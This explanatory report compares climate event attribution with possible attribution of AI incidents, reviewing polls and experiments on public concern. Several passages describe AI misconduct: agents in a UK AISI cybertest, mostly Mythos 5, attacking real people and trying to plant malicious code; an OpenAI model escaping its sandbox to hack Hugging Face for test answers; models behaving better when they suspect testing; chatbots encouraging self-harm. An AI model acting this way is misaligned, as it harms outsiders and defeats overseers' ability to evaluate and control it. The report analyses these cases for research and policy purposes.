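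The best evidence that a storm can change opinion comes from a study of Hurricane Ian, one of the three storms in the Stanford team's research. Arias and Blair (2024), in *In the Eye of the Storm*, scheduled a weekly survey in four southern states for the height of the 2022 hurricane season, expecting a storm to hit while it was running. Ian reached Florida on 28 September. They used 2,563 responses to compare how opinion changed in the counties Ian hit and elsewhere over the same weeks.

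In the ten counties Hurricane Ian hit hardest, belief in climate science, concern about climate change and support for action each rose by 0.31 to 0.45 standard deviations relative to unaffected counties. Support for action rose about as much among Republicans as among Democrats. The attribution sentences in the Yale experiments moved beliefs by about 0.2 standard deviations at most. Five weeks after the storm, Floridians voted on a tax break for homeowners who protect their houses from flooding. Support was slightly higher in the counties Ian had hit harder, but the measure failed because it won 57.3% of the vote and needed 60%.

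The changes in opinion lasted at least a month, but when Arias and Blair surveyed 715 new people in March 2023, nearly six months after the storm, they found no remaining effect. The smaller sample could have missed a modest effect, and they could not tell when between October and March the effect had faded. Still, the result agrees with earlier research in which such effects wore off within weeks or months.

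Arias and Blair found that belief that climate change makes hurricanes more severe rose by 8.4 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, which is harder to reconcile with the Stanford team's finding that attribution did not change on average. Ian may have changed minds mainly where it did the most damage, and averaging over everyone who had been through one of three storms may have hidden this. The discrepancy could also arise because Arias and Blair questioned different people each week. They found few demographic differences between people from affected and unaffected counties, but such checks are less necessary when a survey returns to the same people.

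Within five days of landfall, Claims Journal (2022) was discussing an estimate that climate change had made the rain about 10% heavier. People in Texas could read such reports as easily as people in Florida, so if the news affected everyone equally, its effect would cancel out when Arias and Blair compared counties. Their result therefore mostly measures the effect of living through the hurricane. It includes an effect of attribution news only if people in the storm's path paid more attention to that news or found it more convincing.

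Research on floods in Europe has found smaller effects. The Journal of Politics Blog's *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action* describes a survey of more than 600,000 Germans before and after the deadly floods of July 2021. Direct exposure to the floods had a negligible effect on climate concern and Green Party support in the survey, and on the Green vote in that September's election. An earlier analysis, which Arias and Blair cite, found that the same floods increased the Green vote, so even the result for a single disaster can depend on how researchers measure the effect.

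Repeated disasters might raise lasting concern even if a single one cannot, but the evidence is mixed. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, a University of Cambridge study of British floods and heatwaves found that experiencing them made people expect climate change to affect the UK sooner, but had no large average effect on their concern or behaviour. Several heatwave summers in a row had a clearer effect. In Florida, however, Hurricane Ian's influence seemed to fade faster among people hit by a second hurricane six weeks later.

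### Whether people blame climate change for the right disasters

If rapid studies were informing the public well, people would blame climate change more for heatwaves than for tornadoes, as scientists do. Zanocco, Mote and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Comparing public and scientific extreme event attribution to climate change*, using a representative survey of 1,071 American adults from September 2021. They asked how confident people were in linking the growing frequency and severity of five types of event to human-caused climate change, and compared the answers with the confidence levels in the National Academies' first assessment of event attribution, from 2016.

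| Type of event | Public "very" or "extremely" confident | Scientific confidence, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfires | 47% | Low |
| Extreme heat | 42% | High |
| Extreme rain and flooding | 37% | Medium |
| Hurricanes | 36% | Medium |
| Tornadoes | 33% | Low |

The public's ranking matches the scientists' except on wildfires, which the public ranked higher. The survey followed a historic fire season, and memorable television coverage of the fires may have influenced the answers. The public may also have been right. The 2016 assessment gave wildfire a low rating partly because models simulate fires badly, but Zanocco and colleagues cite research estimating that warming had doubled the area burned in the western United States between 1984 and 2015. The second assessment, in 2026, was more confident about wildfires.

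Individual answers matched the science much less well than the ranking did. For each type of event, Zanocco and colleagues counted two of the five possible answers as aligned with the science, such as "very" or "extremely" confident for heat and "slightly" or "not at all" confident for tornadoes. On average, 38% of answers were aligned, slightly below the 40% expected if people had chosen at random. The typical person matched the scientists on two of the five types of event.

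The score also favors doubtful people, even if they make no distinctions between types of event. Someone who answered "slightly confident" to every question would match the scientists on four types of event, compared with two for "not at all confident" and only one for "very confident". This probably helps to explain why Democrats, who were more confident about every type of event, had lower scores on average. Americans as a group seem to have a rough idea of which disasters climate change affects most, while many individuals seem to apply a general opinion about climate change to all bad weather. The Yale experiments also suggested that people generalize this way, since a sentence about floods changed their beliefs about heatwaves.

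People across the 68 countries in the global survey also rated the hazards similarly, with averages from 3.67 out of 5 for wildfires to 3.94 for heatwaves. Wildfires had the lowest average rating worldwide but the highest in the United States, which suggests that people's answers depend at least partly on the disasters they have recently seen or heard about.

Zanocco and colleagues warn that blaming climate change too readily can distract communities from other causes of a disaster, such as poor forest management or houses built in the wrong place, some of which are quicker to fix.

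### Ten years of rapid studies and of polls

If the rapid studies published since 2015 had a large and lasting effect on the public, the effect might show up in polls that repeat the same question over the years.

The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication has asked American voters for their most important reasons to reduce global warming. Grist's *Do extreme weather events make people care more about climate change?* reports that 28% put preventing extreme weather among their top three reasons in 2017, and 37% did in 2024. The rise was steepest among moderate and conservative Democrats, from less than a third to half. Among liberal and moderate Republicans, the share barely changed. Among conservative Republicans, it rose from 16% to 21%, but the share who said global warming isn't happening also rose, from 27% to 37%.

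The World Risk Poll found little change in concern worldwide over a shorter period. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Experience of serious harm from severe weather increased from 2019 to 2021* reports that the share of people who had suffered serious harm from severe weather, or knew someone who had, rose from 22% to 27%, while the share who called climate change a very serious threat to their country stayed at 41%.

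The American figures are roughly what one would expect whether rapid attribution studies had influenced people open to them or had never been published. Over those years, the weather became more extreme, and wildfire smoke reached cities that had rarely seen it. Politicians argued about climate change throughout, and political events can strongly affect how much attention it gets. Max Boykoff, whose research group tracks climate coverage, told Inside Climate News that coverage had reached its all-time peak in 2009, ahead of the UN climate conference in Copenhagen (Inside Climate News' *Climate Disasters Only Slightly Shift the Political Needle*). That was six years before World Weather Attribution began work. Everyone lived through the same decade, so there is no comparison group that had the disasters and the politics without the studies.

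For the same reason, a flat trend would not show that attribution had failed. Without attribution, concern might have fallen as people turned their attention to the pandemic or rising prices. The average can also stay flat while groups move in opposite directions, as Democrats and conservative Republicans partly did.

Even a real effect would probably be too small for polls to detect. If hearing an attribution result permanently made 2% of listeners more concerned, and a quarter of the population heard one, the national figure for concern would rise by half a percentage point. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. To distinguish a half-point rise from chance, pollsters would need to question roughly 77,000 people before and 77,000 after, and they still would not know what had caused the rise.

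Arias and Blair's method could provide a better test. Their survey was already running when a hurricane arrived, which let them measure its effect on opinion. Researchers could similarly survey people in the days just before and after a rapid study is released, ask whether they had heard the result, and question the same people again six months later.

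## Whether incidents can be attributed to AI capabilities

An experiment like that needs a rapid study to release, and no such study exists for AI. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply event attribution to AI incidents (real events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm or a near miss). In similar work, one team compares how fast recorded harm is growing with how fast people are adopting AI, and others have designed ways to replay a single incident with one component removed.

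### Two worlds for AI

For AI, P1 would be the probability of a given kind of harm with today's AI systems, and P0 would be the probability without them. The harm could be, for instance, a theft of more than $1 billion from a financial company within a year. The climate formulas, including the one for the fraction of attributable risk (FAR), would apply unchanged.

The difficulty is deciding what "without AI" means. A world with no AI at all would also lack spam filters and much of modern banking, and nobody could confidently estimate how much fraud it would have. Comparing against last year's AI systems is more manageable, much as World Weather Attribution compared the June 2026 heatwave with the climates of 1976 and 2003. A regulator deciding whether to allow a more capable model also needs this comparison, because it shows what the extra capability adds. Researchers could instead swap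 one model for a rival, or keep the model and remove its internet access. Each choice gives a different P0, so researchers have to specify the alternative before they can estimate how much AI contributed.

### Involvement and dependence

News reports can often show that AI was involved in a harm, but attribution also requires showing that the harm would have been less likely without AI. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write a letter that he could have written himself in ten minutes, AI was involved, but the probability of the fraud without AI (P0) is hardly lower than the probability with it (P1).

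*AUDITA* (2026) describes a way of auditing groups of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The audit first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then checks whether the harm would still have occurred if the agent had not issued the remaining commands. If an agent should have given an order to stop but didn't, that omission also counts as a possible cause.

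*HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording and replaying systems of AI agents, explains that removing one cause at a time can mislead. Suppose two agents each approve a fraudulent payment, and one approval is enough. If investigators replay the incident after removing just one agent, the payment still goes through, whichever agent they remove, so neither seems to have mattered. HANSARD therefore also replays the incident with the whole group removed and compares the results. The proposal warns against treating the difference as any individual agent's share of the harm.

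The same thing can happen with whole products. A criminal who can choose among five similar chatbots doesn't depend on any one of them, so each developer could truthfully say that its chatbot made no difference. Oil companies can't use this defence as easily in the carbon majors research, because each company's emissions add to the total, so removing them always lowers the temperature slightly.

### A toy fraud wave

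In a hypothetical country, police record 1,000 frauds of a certain kind each month. A new AI tool appears, and a year later the monthly figure is 1,400. If nothing else had changed, the tool would account for 400 of the 1,400, or 29%.

But people also shop online more than they used to. Suppose that this alone would have raised the number of frauds to 1,200. AI then accounts for only 200 frauds, or 14%. The banks may also have adopted AI, with filters that stop 100 frauds a month. If so, there would have been 1,100 frauds if the banks had AI but the criminals didn't.

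| What the comparison world includes | Frauds expected | Extra frauds | Share of the 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as it was a year earlier | 1,000 | 400 | 29% |
| More online payments, no new AI | 1,200 | 200 | 14% |
| More online payments, AI for banks only | 1,100 | 300 | 21% |

The 14% is the net effect of AI on both sides, while the 21% is the effect of giving criminals access to it. A newspaper could defend either figure but would need to state which it was using.

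All three figures assume that victims report the same share of frauds as before. If publicity about AI scams led them to report 10% more, the 1,400 would correspond to 1,273 at the old rate. That is 73 more than the 1,200 expected from online payments alone, which reduces the net share to about 6%. A small error in the reporting rate could therefore more than double the estimated net share.

### Counting incidents

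The most obvious way to estimate P1 and P0 is to count real incidents and compare the count with a baseline. Several public databases record AI incidents. Volunteers build the AI Incident Database, largely from news reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which also draws on the news.

Neither collection is a random sample. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), only a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the media reach the AI Incident Database, and almost all of those come from reports in English. Surprising or controversial events are also more likely to be included. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with what companies disclose to investors, says that such databases over-represent large AI companies from the English-speaking world.

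Slow harms are the hardest to capture in incident databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone could report. The databases therefore tend to miss diffuse hazards, as do the newspapers they draw on.

These biases change over time, which distorts comparisons between years, whereas a constant bias would largely cancel out. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two biases with opposite effects: public interest in AI brings in more reports just as use is growing, while incidents that become routine attract less coverage. The paper tentatively suggests that underreporting is the larger problem, but nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct for it.

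*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) comes closest to an attribution study. It borrows from epidemiology to separate the amount of harm from exposure, defined as the opportunity for harm to occur. Its main example is Americans who seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and it estimates how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

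The raw counts were nearly useless. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the team removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because of two reports about large groups of users or chatbots.

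Mengesha and colleagues then made a separate estimate from usage figures and from data that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had published about its models.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Chatbot encouraged the thoughts or failed to discourage them | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

These figures allow a simple attribution calculation with the previous year's AI as the counterfactual. If chatbots had still given bad responses 60% of the time, the 12 million conversations of 2025 would have included 7.2 million bad responses instead of 4 million. The probability ratio is 33/60, or 0.55, so a bad response was 45% less likely in any one conversation with the newer systems, even though the total number of bad responses rose.

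The numbers are rough. OpenAI measured its models on conversations it called challenging, so applying the results to all such conversations probably exaggerates the harm. The team also had to assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. After allowing for uncertainty, they estimated a 59% chance that harm per conversation was falling while exposure rose, and a 32% chance that the data could not support any classification.

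Cyberattacks and deepfake scams could not be classified because attackers don't disclose how often they use AI, and their failed attempts go unreported. These are among the harms for which people would most like to know what greater AI capability adds.

### Trials with and without AI

Controlled trials don't need a historical baseline. Researchers assign people at random to do a task with or without an AI system, as the Yale team did with its texts about heatwaves. To compare a new model with last year's instead, they would give one group the old model and the other the new one.

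A trial measures what AI does for the people who use it. To get from there to P1 and P0, researchers also need to know how many people use it in the real world. Suppose volunteers who have agreed to receive fake scam messages fall for 2% of those written without AI and 3% of those written with it. If a share u of real scammers use AI, then

P1 = u × 3% + (1 − u) × 2%, and P0 = 2%

With u at 40%, P1 is 2.4% and the FAR is 17%. With u at 10%, P1 is 2.1% and the FAR is 5%. The trial result is the same in both cases, so a team could run a perfect experiment and still have little idea how much real fraud to attribute to AI.

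The example also assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attempts. If the 40% who use AI send twice as many messages as before, there are now 140 messages for every 100 sent before, 80 of them written with AI. The expected number of victims rises from 2 to 3.6, and the FAR is 44%. A trial in which everyone sends the same number of messages would miss most of that increase.

Some harms also can't be tested this way. No ethics committee would let researchers assign a chatbot to people at risk to find out whether it drives them to suicide. But a developer could ethically test a promising new safeguard by giving it to a random half of its users first and comparing the two groups' conversations. The result would still describe only one version of one product. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of bad responses from ChatGPT fell from about 60% in July 2025 to about 8% in October,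 so the results of a six-month trial could be out of date by the time they were published.

### Re-running an incident with another model

Because software can be copied, researchers with the right records can restart an AI agent from the middle of an incident and see what it does under different conditions, or what another model does in its place. Climate scientists have no equivalent test, since they can't rerun the summer of 2003 on a cooler Earth.

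The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had reason to try this kind of attribution after it gave several models a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other models had one such run out of 79.

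The rates are 21% and 1.3%, which gives a probability ratio of about 17 and a FAR of 94%. But the comparison group has only one case, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to more than 100.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a stranger's software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. To find out why the model tried this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues summarised the run until just before the model submitted the code (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They then let Mythos 5 and six other models continue from that point in a simulation with no internet connection.

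Missing information seems to have contributed little to Mythos 5's attacks. The model had described its targets as part of the exercise, so the team added up to 16 statements indicating that the person was real and had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples.

Changing the model made less difference than one might expect. Six of the seven models, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, a newer Anthropic model called Opus 5.5, never attacked.

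The team also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of a similar kind, and here the differences were large:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
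| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Mythos 5 made such an attempt 60 times as likely as it would have been with Opus 5, but only 1.9 times as likely as with GPT-6 Astra.

The replay and the invented scenarios correspond roughly to the storyline and probabilistic methods in climate science. In the replay, the other models inherited a plan that Mythos 5 had already made, much as a storyline study takes the storm as given. Lloyd and Shepherd (2023), in *Foundations of attribution in climate-change science*, point out that such conditional questions can have single-cause answers. The invented scenarios tested how often a model would start on that course of action at all. Together, the two results may mean that Mythos 5 was unusual mainly in how readily it formed such a plan, and less so in carrying it out.

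Attributing the behaviour to greater capability is harder. Among the OpenAI models, the rate rose from 0% to 7% to 32% as they became more capable. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 mostly gave practical obstacles as their reason for stopping, so more capable versions might have continued. But Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, almost never attempted it.

Järviniemi and colleagues do not claim that the fall from 60% to 0.3% shows an improvement in alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as intended. The newer Anthropic models suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested may behave differently elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it stated that the responses to its actions were fabricated. A climate model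 cannot detect that it is being tested, so its storms develop the same way whatever the experiment is for.

The test's design also contributed. Without live internet access, the agents could not have reached anyone outside, so by the same arithmetic the open connection accounts for 100% of the risk. This is consistent with the 94% for the choice of model, because attributable shares can add up to more than 100% when an incident needs several causes at once. A headline that gives only one share can make the other causes seem unimportant.

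Replays also depend on good records. *HANSARD* lists what investigators would need to save: the exact version of each model, its settings, the random seed and every response the agent received from outside. Where an exact repeat is impossible, investigators can run the replay many times and report a range. They cannot replay the incident at all if the developer has withdrawn the model or never kept the records.

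### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On 30 October, Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* that the theft signalled a coming wave of AI hacking. Binance had not yet explained how the hackers got in.

Its initial report came four days later. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, lists a fake interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools among the hackers' methods. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal said that only the AI tool was new. The attackers had used it on 20 October to help reach two more engineers' computers. Segal said of the other steps, which included a fake recruiter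 and reused passwords, that "none of it required a model".

Other accounts gave AI a larger role but differed on which AI. In an interview quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026), Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was making hacking much easier. The headline of Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (2026) attributed the hack to employees' "vibe coding", which means writing software by describing it to an AI.

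Binance's report establishes that an AI tool was involved, but the FAR depends on whether the hackers could have reached those two computers without it. If they had a 90% chance of completing the theft with the tool and a 70% chance without it, the FAR would be 1 − 70/90, or 22%. If the theft required access to the two computers and only the tool could provide it, the FAR would be 100%. If the hackers had already found another way in, it could be close to zero.

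There are too few thefts of this size to estimate a rate, so counting similar events will not show whether the AI tool contributed to this one. Security specialists could instead rebuild the relevant part of Binance's network and have several teams attempt the same steps with and without the tool. That would be a storyline study of the theft, and only Binance has the information to set it up.

### Layoffs and lawsuits

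The investment bank Goldman Sachs counts layoffs that companies attribute to AI. These attributions are subjective, and the companies have an interest in what they report. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating, while a company that is replacing staff with AI may avoid saying so for fear of a backlash.

Suppose a firm with 10,000 employees cuts 1,000 jobs and names AI as the reason. Similar firms that have not adopted AI cut 7% of their staff in the same months because demand is weak. The firm would probably have cut about 700 jobs without AI, so AI accounts for about 300 of the 1,000. A count based on company statements would include either all 1,000 or none, depending on whether the firm named AI as the reason. It would also miss people a firm never hired because software now does the work.

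Economists can estimate what would have happened without AI by comparing many firms that adopted it at different times. For this, they need payroll records more than announcements. The main weakness of this method is that firms choose when to adopt AI. If struggling firms adopt it sooner to save money, economists will mistake job losses that would have happened anyway for effects of AI.

Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide raise the question of whether harm to an individual can be attributed to AI capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues describe several prominent cases from 2024 to 2026 in which people, often teenagers, confided in a chatbot, sometimes over thousands of messages, before they died. The suits allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to mental health problems.

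A user's messages with a chatbot can prove in unusual detail that it was involved in a suicide. It is much harder to show that the death depended on the chatbot, because people already in despair may be more likely to turn to one, and some users would die by suicide anyway. If 10 million people use a chatbot and 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, about 1,000 users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A chatbot may also talk some people out of suicide, and those cases never reach a court or a database.

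Investigators could answer part of the question by giving the recorded conversation to a model with better safeguards and seeing whether it urges the person to get help. This would show whether a safer reply was possible, but not how the person would have responded to it. Population statistics can't settle that for an individual, as in the lawsuit over Juliana Leon's death in the Seattle heat.

Courts don't always require a number, however. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that decisions about legal causation often rest on common sense, and tested how ordinary people judge causation. When an AI system combined a language model with an agentic tool that acted on its output, participants saw the tool as more of a cause. If jurors think the same way, they may put more of the blame on the company whose product took the last step, regardless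 of what a counterfactual analysis would show.

### What climate scientists have and AI researchers lack

The greatest difference between the two fields is that climate scientists can calculate their counterfactual world from physics. Their models are imperfect, but all of them reflect the fact that warmer air can hold more moisture. No comparable theory predicts how much fraud or unemployment there would be without this year's AI, so researchers would have to rely mostly on statistical patterns. *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (2025) shows that this is risky even for weather, because statistical models that were about equally accurate gave widely different attributable shares for the same event.

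AI also changes too fast for the curve-fitting that rapid climate studies depend on. A weather station may have a century of yearly maxima, but a developer may replace a model after only a few months of use, so a 100-year return period would be meaningless for it. Attackers and users also adapt, so the effect of a given capability may be quite different six months later.

Public services hold most weather records, but developers and the companies that use AI hold most of the relevant logs. The law does little to give outsiders access to them. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies must report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to combine the reports or make them public. California's law covers only a few leading developers and the most serious kinds of incident, and it does not provide for public disclosure either.

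The people who know most about an incident often have a stake in the explanation. Zhao had a reason to emphasise how much AI helps hackers in general, and Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls. Anthropic investigated its own model. AISI also had a stake, because it had provided the internet connection.

AISI and Anthropic handled this fairly well. They shared transcripts, published separate analyses and agreed on the main finding, that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated. AISI also arranged for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to review the records. Few companies that suffer or cause an incident would agree to so much scrutiny, so a standing group for AI attribution would probably need a legal right to the logs.

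Speed would be a problem even then. AISI discovered the incident on 28 July and published an account of it a week later, while it was still news. Its analysis with other models, which came closest to showing what would have happened otherwise, appeared on 23 October, nearly three months after the event.

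## Whether attributing AI incidents would change public concern

Even a prompt study of an AI incident would reach people who already have opinions about AI, many of them unfavourable. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly" (76% against 54%). But about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, with little difference between the parties.

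### What people worry about

Americans worry more about AI hacking and job losses than about extinction. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% a high risk of human extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which made people choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

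The number of people who fear the worst outcomes from AI depends heavily on the question asked. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026, while YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covers concern about technology in general.

| Poll | Answer | Share |
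|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| ABC News | AI's growth brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Jain | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

These answers are consistent, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about it.

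In the climate experiments, messages had the largest effect on people whose prior belief was weakest. Quinnipiac found that 25% of Americans were not concerned about AI and human survival and another 35% were only somewhat concerned, so concern could still rise, though by less than it could have a few years ago.

AI has far more room to rise as a priority. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's survey named it as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, while about 2% thought it likely and did. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely treated AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The comparison is rough because the percentages are rounded, but expecting AI to cause extinction seems to have had little effect on people's political priorities. Some may have thought that voting would not help. In Labow's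 poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

Concern has also risen without any attribution studies. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* shows that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT came into wide use. It was 52% again in June 2026. Among adults under 30, it kept rising, from 29% in 2022 to 55% in June 2026.

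### Experiments with headlines and articles

The largest of the experiments on AI messages tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online studies with 10,800 participants in the United States and the UK. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none.

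The existential headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the larger increase would be an effect size of d = 0.23, slightly above that of the best climate messages. But the control group read nothing, so part of the effect may have come from reading anything about AI. On a ten-point scale, the effect was weaker and was not statistically significant after correcting for the many hypotheses tested.

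Concern about immediate harms persisted. In the second study, the existential headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, but the third and largest study found no such drop. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts this as evidence that individuals aren't distracted from immediate harms. It adds that funders and regulators could still be distracted, which a survey of individuals can't rule out.

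Advocates of incident attribution need evidence that news of present AI harms affects concern about future ones. The regressions that Hoes and Gilardi report test only the effects of headlines about existential risk.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* also tested the effect of tone, by randomly giving 1,200 Americans a fearful, hopeful or mixed article about catastrophic AI risk, or no such article. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, while the hopeful one raised support for regulation the most, partly because it made people think regulation could work. An alarming attribution result that offers no remedy might therefore increase worry more than support for action.

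Reassuring messages can also change public opinion. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI's environmental effects on 2,142 Americans. Positive messages made people more optimistic and lowered their support for regulation.

The closest thing to a test using a real incident was much less rigorous. In July and August 2026, Engagious, a message-testing firm, ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to a script. In the first round, the script cited the heads of AI companies to support its warnings of catastrophe, which conservatives found unconvincing. In the second, it described how an OpenAI model had escaped a test that summer and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial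 tests* (2026) reports that this had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that risks which had sounded like fearmongering became plausible.

Engagious gives no numbers and did not randomly assign people to the scripts. It also changed other parts of the script, which now acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Participants responded by mentioning *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so some of the effect may have come from films they remembered. Participants in the first round had also supported all six proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that support doesn't depend on that worry.

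None of these experiments told people how much AI had contributed to an incident. To test whether that information affects concern, researchers could give randomly chosen groups the same account of a fraud with different endings: one that does not mention AI, one that says the fraudsters used it, one that says AI had tripled the odds of the fraud, and one that says AI had made little difference. If the last two groups ended up equally worried, the estimate would not have affected their concern. The researchers would also need to ask again some weeks later to see whether any effect lasted.

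### Polls before and after the Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, as Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Bailey (2026) reports in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* that the agent had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. It escaped its isolated environment and exploited previously unknown software flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems.

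Polls taken before and after the break-in show no clear jump in concern. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. In September, the figure was 53%. But this question was a poor way to detect a reaction, because people could find the break-in alarming without expecting it to affect their daily lives. The question on human survival would have been better, though the September release gives no March figure for it.

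Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a rise in concern but doesn't show that the incident caused it. The share who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. Both polls came after the incident, and the change is no larger than the September poll's 3-point margin of error. Other AI news was also drawing attention. An Anthropic researcher had resigned over the existential threat from AI, and 69% of respondents had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found a larger change, with the share of Americans angry about AI rising from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, but that period is far too long to credit the change to one event.

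Many people may not have noticed the incident. Most participants in Engagious's focus groups had not heard of it, although the groups were too small to represent the country.

Pew could have run a better test by asking the respondents to its June survey the same questions again in late July. They all belonged to a standing panel, and the survey had ended 18 days before Hugging Face's disclosure, so a repeat would have shown whether those who heard about the incident changed their minds. It would still have measured the effect of the incident and its coverage, not the effect of an attribution study.

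### Are today's incidents evidence of catastrophe?

Even if attribution made people worry more about fraud or chatbots, it's not obvious that they should then worry more about losing control of AI. A heatwave is an instance of the trend that climate scientists warn about. The warming that made June 2026 hotter will make later summers hotter still, and the measured change helps scientists estimate by how much. But a fraud committed with AI is not a small version of losing control of it, because the AI does what the fraudster asks. Loss of control would mean that an AI pursued something its operators did not want and they could not stop it.

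The public seems to make a similar distinction. Hoes and Gilardi analysed which answers tended to go together and found that ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate groups. This finding describes how people think about the risks and can't show whether they are in fact connected.

Probability theory gives a way to judge how much an incident should change someone's mind:

odds after = odds before × P(incident if control will be lost) / P(incident if it won't)

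Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of AI, which is odds of 1 to 9. AI-assisted fraud is about equally likely whether or not that happens, so their estimate should stay at about 10%, even if a perfect attribution study shows that AI doubled the amount of fraud. An incident that is twice as likely in a world heading for loss of control would raise the estimate to 18% (odds of 2 to 9), and one that is five times as likely would raise it to 36% (odds of 5 to 9).

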